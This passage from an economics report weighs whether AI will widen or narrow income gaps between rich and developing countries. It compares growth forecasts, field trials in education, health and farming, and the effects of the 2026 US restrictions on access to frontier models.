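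Better policy removes most of this gap. Shipena (2025), in *AI trade gains could lift low-and middle-income economies*, reports gains of 11% for low-income, 12.4% for middle-income and 12.2% for high-income countries under "policy catch-up". With faster adoption as well, low-income countries gain 15.3% and middle-income countries 14.4%. The WTO describes partial catch-up as closing half the gap in digital infrastructure and using AI more widely. According to eTrade for all, a UN-led development partnership, one version also assumes that simpler AI tools, which help low- and medium-skilled workers most, become more important.

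These scenarios estimate how much countries would gain by catching up, but not how likely they are to do so. Halving the infrastructure gap by 2040 would require a lot of investment in countries where many people still lack electricity.

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, forecast gains for the members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and for the G20. For each sector they calculate

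productivity gain = gain per task × exposure × rise in adoption.

In experiments, AI improved performance by between 14% in customer service and 56% in coding. Filippucci and colleagues use a gain of 30%. If AI can help with 40% of a sector's tasks and the share of firms using it rises by 50 percentage points, the sector's productivity rises by 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6%. If AI can help with only 20% of tasks and the share of firms using it rises by 25 points, productivity rises by only 1.5%.

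If AI spreads about as fast as computers and the internet did, it is forecast to add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person over ten years. The gains are about 50% larger if it spreads like mobile phones and 40% smaller if it spreads like electricity. The United States is near the top of the range, and richer countries generally gain more. The forecasts cover large developing economies such as India and Brazil, but not the poorest countries.

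Shares would change little even at the extremes of this range. If every developing country gained 0.1 percentage points a year and every other country gained 0.95, developing countries' share would fall from 35% to about 33% in ten years.

Filippucci and colleagues also tested whether a country could benefit from AI without using it. In Latin American and central and eastern European OECD members, productivity gains abroad account for up to half of the total benefit, because AI makes imports cheaper. But if a country doesn't adopt AI while all the others do, it also has to sell its exports at lower prices, so it gains little overall. Its firms might learn to use AI by importing from leading AI users. Under strong assumptions about this learning, the productivity gains in some Latin American countries triple.

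### Warnings of a second Great Divergence

In *The Next Great Divergence*, UNDP argues that poorer countries have less capacity to benefit from AI and are more vulnerable to disruption from it. For example, they have less money to retrain workers who lose their jobs. UNDP doesn't forecast how much each income group will gain, but it suggests that AI could add two percentage points or more to annual GDP growth, over twice the highest figure in Filippucci and colleagues' central scenario. If AI added two points a year to growth in rich countries only, developing countries' share of world GDP would fall from 35% to about 31% in ten years.

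Yusuf is more cautious in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of AI*, a background paper for the same project. He describes hopes in emerging economies that TFP could begin adding two to four percentage points a year to growth, but finds no rise in TFP growth since the first GPT model appeared in 2018. He considers the data on developing Asia too limited for convincing answers. He also notes that the productivity boost from computers took decades to arrive and faded within a few years.

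The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI could cause a second divergence and compares countries' investment, AI models and usage. The United States leads on most measures. The paper's forecasts come from other economists and cover either the United States or the whole world. Apart from one estimate for full automation, the forecast effects range from about 1% to 45% of GDP, mostly over ten years.

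The council argues that a boom in AI investment, which raised American GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, seems to rule out the lowest estimates. This argument is weak because building a data centre adds to GDP during construction, whether or not the AI it runs later makes anyone more productive.

The exception is a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which machines can do all human work and the economy grows by 45% a year. At that rate, output multiplies by 41 in ten years, whereas a one-off gain of 45% spread over the same period adds 3.8% a year to growth. The council leaves such AI out of its analysis.

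### Why full-automation models give such different answers

The table compares the forecasts with Latham-Proença's estimate of the cost of late adoption. The changes in share are calculated from each forecast's results. The rows for the WTO and Filippucci and colleagues use the World Bank's figure of 35% as the starting share.

| Forecast | Horizon | Size of the AI gain | Gap between income groups | Developing countries' share of world GDP |
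|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerutti and colleagues, low case | 10 years | World GDP +1.3% | United States +1.8%, low-income +0.9% | 39.4% to 39.2% |
| Cerutti and colleagues, high case | 10 years | World GDP +4% | United States +5.4%, low-income +2.7% | 39.4% to 39.0% |
| WTO, no catch-up | To 2040 | World GDP +12% to 13% | High-income +14%, low-income +8% | 35% to 34.4% |
| WTO, policy catch-up | To 2040 | World GDP +12% to 13% | High-income +12.2%, low-income +11% | About unchanged |
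| Filippucci and colleagues | 10 years | 0.1 to 0.95 points a year | Not given by income group | 35% to 33% at the extreme |
| UNDP | Not given | 2 points a year or more | No estimate | No estimate |
| Council of Economic Advisers, survey of forecasts | Mostly 10 years | GDP +1% to 45% | No estimate | No estimate |
| Latham-Proença, full automation with a ten-year lag | 25 years | Frontier growth reaches 18% a year | The lag alone opens a fivefold gap | 20% to 5%, without China |

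The longer horizon explains only a small part of the difference. In the IMF's model, AI raises TFP once, and firms then invest more because their workers can make better use of machines. With the Cobb–Douglas formula and a capital share of one third, a 4.3% rise in TFP eventually increases output by about 6.5%. Growth then returns to its previous rate. Under full automation, growth could stay high because machines could keep building machines.

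The forecasts also base their estimates of what AI can do on older systems. Filippucci and colleagues count a task as exposed if the language models of 2023 could help people do it much faster. Cerutti and colleagues use an index from 2021, before ChatGPT, and count an occupation as highly exposed if it scores above the median. An AI that could do twice as much would raise many occupations' scores, but about half of all occupations would still be above the median. Better AI therefore can't increase this measure of exposure, so the model can only account for it through a larger American gain.

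### Which assumptions has AI progress overtaken?

The estimates of exposure and of the gain per task are out of date. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, the length of software tasks that AI could complete had doubled every seven months for six years, but in January the Council still judged that AI agents couldn't carry out substantial projects alone. By December, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The gain measured when a chatbot helps someone write faster is a poor guide to the gain from an agent that does the whole job. Rich countries have more of this work, so updating the estimates would probably widen the gap in gains between them and poorer countries.

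Rapid progress also makes a single gain per decade less plausible. If five gains as large as the IMF's high case followed one another, developing countries' share would eventually fall from 39.4% to about 37.3%. This loss is much larger than the loss from a single gain, but still far smaller than the one in Latham-Proença's central scenario.

The forecasts assume that production needs people, which is still true despite recent progress in AI. AI can do much more office work than the models assume, but most physical work still needs people. The forecasts could become badly wrong if robots became able to do that work.

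Better AI models don't guarantee faster adoption. Fan and Nguyen's data suggest that the forecasts may understate the initial gap between countries. They estimate that time savings, relative to GDP, are seven times as large in high-income countries as in middle-income ones. In the IMF's high case, the largest gain is only about two and a half times the smallest. But even if those time savings turned fully into output, developing countries' share of world GDP would fall by less than one percentage point.

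The preparedness index could err in the other direction. It assigns smaller gains to countries with weak infrastructure and few skilled workers, but a technology can be most useful where the alternatives are worst. Cerutti and colleagues themselves cite M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile payment system, which spread faster and more widely than mobile payments in rich countries because it let people without access to a bank branch send and save money by phone.

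## Could cheap expertise help poorer countries catch up faster?

Poor countries are short of doctors, engineers, teachers and managers. If AI makes expertise cheap everywhere, these countries could gain proportionally more than rich countries, which already have plenty of it. The World Bank bases its *World Development Report 2026* on this argument. At the launch in August, the bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, said AI had thrown developing economies "a lifeline".

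### Why scarcity could make AI more valuable

High-income countries have 104 radiologists per million people, and low-income countries have about one. In Nigeria, a government farming adviser may have to serve 5,000 to 10,000 farmers, while the UN recommends one adviser per 500 to 2,000 rural inhabitants. Training more experts is slow and expensive, and a doctor takes almost a decade to train.

Suppose a chemical plant in a rich country has experienced engineers and gets 90% of the output its equipment could produce. A plant in a poor country has the same equipment but no chemical engineer, and badly set temperatures and slow repairs keep it at 60%. If an AI model can do most of what a good engineer does, the rich country's plant might reach 95% and the poor country's 90%. Output rises by 6% in the first plant and 50% in the second, which almost closes the gap between them.

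AI can make scarce expertise go further even if it can't do an expert's whole job. It can take over the hardest tasks so people with less training can do the rest. For example, a nurse can take a scan that software then reads. AI can also reduce the time teachers spend marking, which gives them more time to explain. According to the World Bank, expertise also makes existing equipment more productive. At a hydroelectric plant in Honduras, for example, AI models have identified potential faults before anything broke down.

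Countries don't need to build their own frontier models to get these benefits, and some firms have adopted AI quickly. In the World Bank's surveys of formal firms with at least five employees, the share using AI in Kenya and Nigeria rose from under 5% in 2022 to about 40% in 2025, similar to the share in the United States. More advanced use is less common. About 10% of firms across six developing countries use AI agents or automate processes with AI, compared with 24% of American firms. The surveys miss most workers, because almost 90% of those in low- and lower-middle-income countries work in businesses with fewer than ten people.

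### Fewer jobs at risk, but fewer jobs to improve

The World Bank estimates that generative AI could make 16.2% of jobs in developing countries more productive and put another 4.5% at risk. In high-income countries, the shares are 18.7% and 14.2%. Developing countries therefore have 3.6 jobs that AI could improve for every job at risk, compared with 1.3 in high-income countries.

Low exposure to AI limits the gains as well as the losses, because a chatbot can neither replace someone who carries bricks nor make that person much more productive. If AI saved a fifth of the labour cost in every exposed job, whether by replacing the worker or helping, and these jobs paid average wages, the total saving would be 4.1% of labour costs in developing countries and 6.6% in high-income ones. To match that 6.6%, developing countries would need to save about 1.6 times as much per exposed job. The chemical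 plant shows how that could happen. But if the share of exposed jobs using AI were only half as large in developing countries as in rich ones, they would need to save 3.2 times as much in each job where they used it.

These figures count only existing jobs, so they leave out an important part of the optimistic case. All low-income countries together have fewer than 1,000 radiologists. Software that reads scans would therefore affect almost no jobs there, but it could give many patients a service they have never had. Forecasts that multiply a productivity gain by exposure miss this benefit.

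Some evidence suggests that low exposure to AI has protected jobs so far. After ChatGPT's release, online job postings for work that AI can easily replace fell in high-income countries. In developing countries, the average effect was much smaller and could be due to chance, according to research for the World Bank. In South Asia, however, monthly listings for the most exposed white-collar occupations fell by about 20%.

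In the World Bank's own growth scenarios, AI nonetheless raises growth more in rich countries. In the most optimistic one, potential growth (the rate an economy can sustain) during the 2020s rises from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies, but only from 4.1% to 4.9% in emerging and developing ones. The poorer group's lead in growth shrinks from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. If that group started with 42% of world output, its share would reach 45% after ten years instead of 49%. However, about two-thirds of the gap in productivity gains comes from wider adoption in advanced economies, so faster adoption in poorer countries would narrow it.

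The scenarios also contradict the World Bank's most ambitious claim, that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. If annual growth rose from 4.1% to 4.9%, a century's worth of growth at the old rate would still take 84 years. The claim is more plausible for a single service, such as reading scans, than for national income.

### What have field experiments found?

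The table shows results from studies that the World Bank reviews. It gives test results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.36 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 64th percentile.

| Use of AI | Place and design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maths tutoring by text message | Ghana, randomised trial, two half-hour sessions a week for eight months | Test scores up 0.36 standard deviations |
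| Tutoring with a chatbot | Nigeria, randomised trial | Overall score up 0.31, end-of-term exam up 0.21 |
| Unrestricted chatbot during practice | Türkiye, randomised trial | Later exam score down 0.09 |
| Business advice over WhatsApp | Kenya, field experiment with small firms | Stronger firms did better, weaker firms did worse |
| Examples of how other firms use AI | More than 500 start-ups in middle- and high-income countries, field experiment | AI adoption up 44%, revenue almost doubled |
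| Alerts and feedback for health workers | Kenya, clinical trial | Better records and closer adherence to guidelines, but no significant improvement in patients' health |
| Advice for pregnant women and new mothers | Kenya, randomised trial in 40 health facilities | Mothers knew more and sought care more often |
| Screening for diabetic eye disease | Clinics in Bangladesh | 39.5% more patients screened per day |

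Some of the best evidence comes from tutoring. Six randomised experiments in China, Ghana, Nigeria, Türkiye and the United States found an average gain of 0.12 standard deviations from about 30 sessions. The World Bank equates this to at least 0.56 years of schooling, partly because students in many developing countries learn little in an ordinary year. This conversion is only a rough guide, since it would put the Ghanaian programme at 1.7 years, while the Bank describes that programme as worth nearly one. The Ghanaian programme cost only about $5 per student. The Bank warns that published results from a few small pilots may overstate the average effect.

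The experiment in Türkiye shows that a tutor can raise students' output without teaching them anything. Students with an unrestricted chatbot did better while they had it, but worse than other students once researchers took it away. A version with safeguards largely avoided this harm but didn't raise exam scores either.

The Kenyan business trial is a bigger problem for the argument that AI helps most where skills are scarce, because the people who most need an expert may be least able to notice when an AI is wrong. Owners of weaker firms tended to follow generic advice even when it didn't suit their business, while owners of stronger firms asked for more specific advice and used it better. In a Nigerian study, health workers liked an AI model's feedback but couldn't reliably tell good advice from bad.

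This problem is smaller when AI does a whole task and someone has already tested its accuracy. A nurse doesn't need to judge each reading of an eye scan if the software is reliable on local patients. Better models should also give fewer bad answers. The Kenyan business study appeared in 2024, so its results may understate what current models can do. But even an excellent model will lack any details about a shop or patient that the shopkeeper or nurse leaves out, unless it can get them from local data.

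The health trials show how weak the evidence still is. A literature search conducted for the World Bank found nearly 10,000 studies of AI in health care, but only 17 measured whether AI help for frontline workers in poor settings caused changes in patients' health or in the quality, quantity or cost of care. When health camps in Nigeria added AI-read X-rays to symptom checks, they found only eight more cases of tuberculosis, at a much higher cost.

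Farming studies report some of the largest gains, but often with weaker methods. In several African countries, farmers who used the Virtual Agronomist service had yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbours who didn't use it. The users chose to join, so they may already have been better farmers or had more money for fertiliser. In Ethiopia, wheat yields rose by 38% when a programme for more than 50,000 farmers replaced standard fertiliser recommendations with advice for each plot. Research in the Indian state of Telangana found that monsoon forecasts brought farmers more than half the benefit of large-scale irrigation schemes. Unlike irrigation, a forecast can reach millions of farmers at little extra cost.

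### From better services to faster growth

Even a large gain in one activity can have a small effect on national growth. Suppose farming produces a quarter of a country's GDP, and AI advice raises output by 20% on half the farms. GDP rises by 2.5%. If the advice takes ten years to spread, it adds about 0.25 percentage points a year to growth, and then the boost ends. The gain would be smaller if the larger harvest lowered crop prices.

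Better schooling takes longer to raise output. If AI tutoring gives every student the equivalent of 0.56 extra years of schooling, and each year makes a worker 10% more productive, output per worker eventually rises by about 5.6%. But if new graduates replace one worker in 40 each year, the full gain takes 40 years and adds just over 0.1 percentage points a year to growth.

*What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), a report by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examines which constraints hold countries back and which of them AI relaxes. It considers three explanations for why countries stay poor: geography (including tropical diseases, heat and poor soils), bad government, and the lack of a route into manufacturing for export.

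AI helps most clearly with geographic obstacles such as disease and climate, because many of them persist partly for lack of knowledge. It could help researchers find drugs for neglected tropical diseases, which account for about 12% of the world's disease burden but receive less than 1% of research spending. It could also speed up the breeding of crops that tolerate heat and drought. But Rethink Priorities concludes that geography is probably not the main obstacle to growth in many poor countries.

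AI could make government better or worse. It can help a competent tax office find evasion, but it can't make a government tax its political allies. Rethink Priorities warns that cheap surveillance could keep bad governments in power. Rulers have often had a reason to provide schools and roads because they needed productive workers, and automation could reduce that need.

Manufacturing matters because factories in poor countries, unlike most farms and services, have tended to catch up with the most productive ones even under bad government. Rethink Priorities therefore worries that the loss of export manufacturing could outweigh gains in health and farming. The optimistic case requires that geography be the main constraint, that AI not make government much worse, and that the manufacturing route survive or have a credible replacement.

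These conditions are probably too strict. AI could help factories directly by supplying engineering and management expertise, so geography may not be the main constraint. Rethink Priorities also doesn't estimate the size of the benefits and harms, and poor countries could still catch up under many combinations of the two. But Rethink Priorities is right that a shortage of expertise is rarely a country's only problem.

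### A plant that also lacks reliable power

Suppose the poor country's chemical plant could make 100 tonnes a day if it ran perfectly around the clock, but it has electricity for only 12 hours a day. Without an engineer, it makes 60% of the 50 tonnes it could make in those hours, or 30 tonnes.

| | Power for 12 hours a day | Power for 24 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| No engineer | 30 tonnes | 60 tonnes |
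| AI does the engineer's work | 45 tonnes | 90 tonnes |

AI raises output by 50% with or without reliable power, but it adds twice as many tonnes when the power stays on. With 12 hours of power, the plant still makes less than half of the 95 tonnes that the rich country's plant now makes. If each batch took 20 hours and a power cut ruined it, AI would be worthless, because the plant would make nothing however good its engineer was.

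But an AI engineer can also make it worthwhile to fix the power supply. Suppose running a generator for the other 12 hours costs as much per day as the plant earns on 35 tonnes. Without an engineer, the plant would make only 30 tonnes in those hours, so the generator would lose money. With AI it would make 45, so the owner buys the generator. The plant then makes 90 tonnes a day, worth 55 after paying for the generator, compared with 45 if it had AI but no generator.

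The same reasoning applies to other investments. Once a factory has someone who can keep its machines running, a bank might lend to it and a foreign company might supply it with better equipment. The gain from AI would then include the techniques and machines that firms adopt because expertise has become cheap.

### Did mobile phones and mobile money speed up growth?

Mobile phones let people in many poor countries get phone service without waiting for a landline, and mobile money did something similar for banking. It is reasonable to hope that AI will let these countries skip some of the decades it takes to train enough experts.

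Rethink Priorities reports that Kenya's mobile money service, M-Pesa, reduced poverty and helped families keep up their spending after setbacks. The evidence that mobile money raised national productivity growth is considerably weaker. Most customers used it for payments rather than to build up capital. Cheaper payments make people better off, but once everyone has them, they stop adding to growth.

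Mobile phones spread quickly, but Imam and Temple found no clear sign that countries left the lowest productivity group faster after phones and the internet arrived. Phones may still have affected growth, since wars, commodity prices and other shocks in the same countries could have hidden the effect.

AI is spreading even faster. According to the World Bank, the internet took six years longer to reach 3% of people in developing countries than in high-income ones, while ChatGPT took only five months longer. Mobile phones show that fast adoption isn't enough for poorer countries to catch up, but AI could affect growth in ways that phones can't. A mechanic can phone someone who knows how to repair a machine, but an AI model might explain the repair when nobody nearby knows how.

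AI could also help small businesses borrow to invest. Many can't get loans because they have no credit history, but lenders can now use AI to judge them by their payment records instead. M-Pesa's operator has aimed this kind of credit scoring at 18 million Kenyans without bank accounts. The effect on growth will depend on whether people use the loans to buy equipment or to get through a bad month.

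### When would the optimistic case win?

If AI has only modest effects on growth, a one-off benefit to poorer countries could be enough to stop AI from widening the income gap. In the high case of the IMF's global model, AI raises GDP by 2.7 percentage points less in the low-income group than in the United States. An extra gain of about 2.6% in the low-income group would offset that difference, and the farming example alone provides almost that much. The much larger gap that existed before AI would remain.

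If AI leads to heavy automation, the size of a one-off gain matters much less than the speed of adoption. In Latham-Proença's central scenario, where developing countries get the boost to growth ten years late, a one-off 20% rise in their output would make up for only about 14 months of the delay. Even a 50% rise, the gain at the chemical plant, would make up for only about two and a half years.

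Cheap expertise could do more by shortening the delay. If AI engineers and technicians halved poorer countries' tenfold cost disadvantage in using machines, the delay would be three years shorter, and income after the transition would be about 60% higher than with the full delay. For this to happen, AI would have to cut the cost of using machines more in poor countries than in rich ones, which is plausible where machines are expensive because technicians are scarce.

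Some evidence suggests that better information can lead people to invest. After receiving monsoon forecasts, some farmers in Telangana spent up to a third more on their farms, while others cut back and saved up to $560. By contrast, the Kenyan business adviser mainly helped owners who were already doing well. For the optimistic case to outweigh the pessimistic one, AI has to help poor countries adopt other techniques faster, not only raise the output of people who already have skills.

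## Could the leading countries withhold AI or outgrow everyone else?

Poorer countries can benefit from cheap AI expertise only if they have access to it. American companies build most of the strongest models, and in 2026 the US government limited access to several of them. Waiting a few weeks for access does other countries little harm, but longer delays could matter more. Developing countries' share of world GDP could also fall if AI makes large economies grow faster than small ones, even if every country can use it.

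### Why American buyers might come first

Leicht gives three reasons for the United States to serve its own firms first. Rivals can copy a model by training their own on its answers, a technique called distillation. Criminals or hostile governments can use the model for attacks. And if computing power is scarce, serving foreign customers leaves less for Americans. In each case, the simplest response is to sell only to trusted buyers, most of whom will be American.

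In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company offered it to a small group of partners, and Leicht notes that the initial group included no firm or government outside the United States. When Anthropic wanted to add more partners, the US government intervened, citing security and limited computing power. By late May, a few American firms had a head start of about two months.

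Some allies did get access. On 1 June the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic to use Mythos, according to PPC Land. Most developing countries have much less to bargain with than the European Union does.

### The restrictions of summer 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that told agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The public may have to wait longer. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

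Ten days later, on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 that the company had just released with strong safeguards for general use. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic had to withdraw both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

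The government imposed the controls after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. It lifted them on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of US organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for others.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was similarly restricted before its launch. At the government's request, OpenAI initially gave access to about 20 companies, starting on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access customer by customer. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this the normal process, partly because it kept the best tools from "global partners".

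| Model | Who had access first | How long others waited |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos, April | A few US firms | About two months by late May |
| Fable 5, June | Everyone for three days, then nobody | Under three weeks, including in the United States |
| Mythos 5, June | Selected US organisations | International partners were still waiting on 30 June |
| GPT-5.6, June | About 20 companies | 13 days |

A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed permission for the wider release on 9 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that other companies could hardly treat the government's requests as voluntary after the action against Anthropic. The administration reportedly completed its framework in August but kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many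 Open Questions* that it was still unclear whether the framework would prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Of Leicht's predictions, the one about misuse has the most support from these events, because the government's main concern was hacking. Limited computing power played a part in the Mythos dispute, but there is less evidence that fear of copying drove these decisions. The Fable 5 ban was a poor way to favour American firms, since they lost access too. A company able to verify its users' nationality could keep serving Americans during a future ban.

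The government's legal power to do this again is uncertain. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, export-control law does not easily apply to model access. In May 2025, the Commerce Department rescinded the rule that would have covered model weights.

### What does a delay of a few months cost?

Latham-Proença's formula for late adoption, exp(BD), gives a rough answer. The table applies it to shorter delays and two of the growth rates discussed earlier, starting from 2% a year.

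| Delay | Income lost if frontier growth reaches 5% | Income lost if frontier growth reaches 18% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.5% | 3% |
| 6 months | 1.5% | 8% |
| 2 years | 6% | 27% |
| 10 years | 26% | 80% |

A country suffers even these small losses only if access to the model is what holds it back. If a factory in Lilongwe has to wait ten years for affordable robots and reliable electricity, getting the software two months late may make no difference.

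Leicht worries that the effects of a permanent two-month lag could compound. In Latham-Proença's model, those effects stop growing once both countries have the full boost to growth. But Leicht also points to activities in which AIs compete directly, such as hacking, financial trading and supplying services on a large scale, where an excellent model can still lose to a better one. If two outsourcing companies bid for the same contract, the one with a slightly better model might win all of it.

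### Open-weight models as an alternative

A country without access to the best American models could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run because its developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the frontier by months, so a country would lose much less by switching to one than by having no AI.

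Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at certain chokepoints. The US government has only a narrow legal path to regulating these models, according to Thorlin (2026) in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*. A country would still need chips to run the model, or a cloud company willing to run it.

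The Fable 5 dispute provided a small test of how replaceable an American model is. Anthropic found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the software weaknesses that had prompted the ban. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted the ban lifted. Several weaker American models could also identify the weaknesses, so the test reveals little about harder tasks. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that American restrictions could help Chinese companies win foreign customers, which gives the US government a reason to keep the restrictions short.

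Leicht doubts that this alternative will last. Training and running advanced models is becoming more expensive, the companies just behind the frontier have less money for chips, and Chinese firms seem to be giving up open release. They still release some models openly. In November, Willison (2026) wrote about running Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop. But a model that small isn't evidence that Chinese companies still publish their best ones.

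If they stopped, other countries could still buy access from them, but would need the Chinese government's permission and have to pay the companies' prices. A country that could use only old open-weight models would fall further behind each year. In the 18% case, lengthening the delay from six months to two years would raise the loss of income from 8% to 27%.

### When larger economies grow faster

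A country could lose most of its share of world output even if nobody withheld AI from it. Tom Davidson explains how in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), though he says he holds his conclusions lightly.

When machines build machines at a constant rate, countries that save equally keep their relative sizes. Davidson expects growth to accelerate instead after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do both cognitive and physical work. An economy could then spend its output on making more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. Combined with the feedback loops that already exist, such as better technology, this would make growth faster and faster. Davidson represents it with the equation

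Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t),

where Y0 is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output t years later, and k is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate.

Suppose two economies that neither trade nor share technology start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 0.0005. At first the larger grows by 3% a year and the smaller by 2%.

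| Years | Output of larger economy | Output of smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Four months later, the larger economy's output in the equation becomes infinite and its share approaches 100%. A real economy would reach limits on energy and materials first, so the equation can describe only part of its growth. The smaller economy's share falls from 40% to 2% in 33 years, but its output almost triples.

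The equation depends on total output, not income per person, so India would outgrow Switzerland if every country grew alone. Small countries, rich or poor, would lose share fastest.

Davidson calculates that for one country to produce nearly everything, output would eventually have to double every couple of years. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth this much, but he thinks even faster growth is possible, with both AI and physical infrastructure doubling within weeks at the limits of technology.

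### Why a leader would need more than half of world output

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow alone, other countries could trade with each other and, as a larger combined economy, outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

Davidson thinks the United States could reach that level through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The multiplier has to apply to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, because eight times the current 25% share would be 200%. Multiplying the ratio by eight takes it from 25:75 to 200:75, which is a share of 73%.

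If the relative sizes of all other economies stayed the same, developing countries other than China would then produce 7% or 8% of world output instead of 19%. But one historical example is weak support for such a forecast, and Britain's lead later shrank as other countries adopted its technology.

The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so they could form a bloc without waiting for the American share to rise. China could lead a rival bloc if it pulled ahead in AI. In the model, a developing country inside the winning bloc would grow with it, while one outside would lose nearly all of its share of world output.

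Members of a bloc might hesitate to join in outgrowing other countries, because some members could later outgrow the rest of the bloc. If 51 of 100 equally large economies outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

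No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in several countries, including ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output by two-thirds. A country with more than half of world output would keep that share, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover in under two years. It could also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

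The assumption that everyone suffers equally matters because if a country with 70% of world output lost two-thirds of its own output while the rest of the world lost nothing, its share would fall to 44%, and the others could outgrow it. A leader that depended heavily on foreign chipmaking machines might be in that position.

### Can a leader keep its technology to itself?

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Other countries can copy techniques that a leader has to invent. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting methods that already existed elsewhere. AI developers also copy each other. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by using and improving on American training methods. Davidson thinks OpenAI made systems like its o1 model much easier to build when it announced o1 with a graph of how performance rose with computing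 power.

Stopping the spread of this technology would be difficult. Companies abroad can train their own models on the answers of any model they can use, and can take apart any robot or chip they can buy. American companies would also compete to sell to them. The US government would have to block sales that raised American GDP in order to increase the country's share of future world GDP.

Davidson therefore concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world only through a deliberate, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely scenario is that a US-led group of countries would extend today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in the United States and used obedient AI to run the government might also try to stop technology from spreading.

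The events of 2026 show that the American government can interrupt access to a model within hours, but not that it would accept years of lost sales to stay ahead. It restored access to Fable 5 in under three weeks, and its stated concern was security, not America's share of world output.

### Where would the robots be built?

Another reason Davidson expects technology to spread is that AGI would provide abundant cognitive work, which is most useful when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. For example, American AI might direct workers in existing German factories to build new robots. Those robots would build the next generation of robots in Germany, so much of the growth would take place there.

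A ban on such sales would cost American AI companies much of their revenue and might send their customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States, even if the country has a large lead in AI.

But producing robots in Germany doesn't guarantee that Germans will receive the income. If a single American company sold the AI, it could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gain. If several competed, the German factory owners might keep most of it. Davidson also asks whether American companies could use their profits to buy up the world's factories over time, in which case other countries would keep their share of GDP but lose much of their share of GNI.

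The argument is more reassuring for developing countries that already have industry. Viet Nam, Mexico and India have factories that AI could direct. Malawi has workers and land but few factories, so robot production would be less likely to start there.

### Would copying speed up along with growth?

Critics of Davidson's argument think that technology would spread too slowly to matter. Spying, leaks and taking products apart happen at human speed. If AI made the leader's technology advance 100 times as fast as it does now, then in the year a foreign company took to copy a product, the leader would make a century of progress at today's pace. There would also be fewer secrets to steal from people, because AI systems would do most of the research.

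Davidson replies that AI should speed up copying as much as invention. An engineer who can examine a finished product has more information than one who starts from nothing, and both could use AI. His critics accept this if the two sides have similarly good AI, but they expect the leader to keep its best systems for itself, so that everyone else has to copy with much weaker ones.

Access therefore matters much more if growth keeps accelerating. Suppose a second country follows exactly the same path as the leader in Davidson's equation, but D years later. The gap between them is

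leader's output / follower's output = 1 + gD,

where g is the leader's current growth rate. With a delay of six months, the leader's output is 9% higher when it is growing at 18% a year, 50% higher at 100% a year and six times as high at 1,000% a year. The delay stays the same, but the leader produces more and more in those six months.

Such a gap could still close. Davidson expects growth to slow once technology approaches its limits, which would let other countries catch up. The leading country could prevent this by claiming unowned resources, above all in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If it took most of the solar system's resources while far ahead, its lead could become permanent. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of those resources.

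## What could developing countries do to keep or raise their share?

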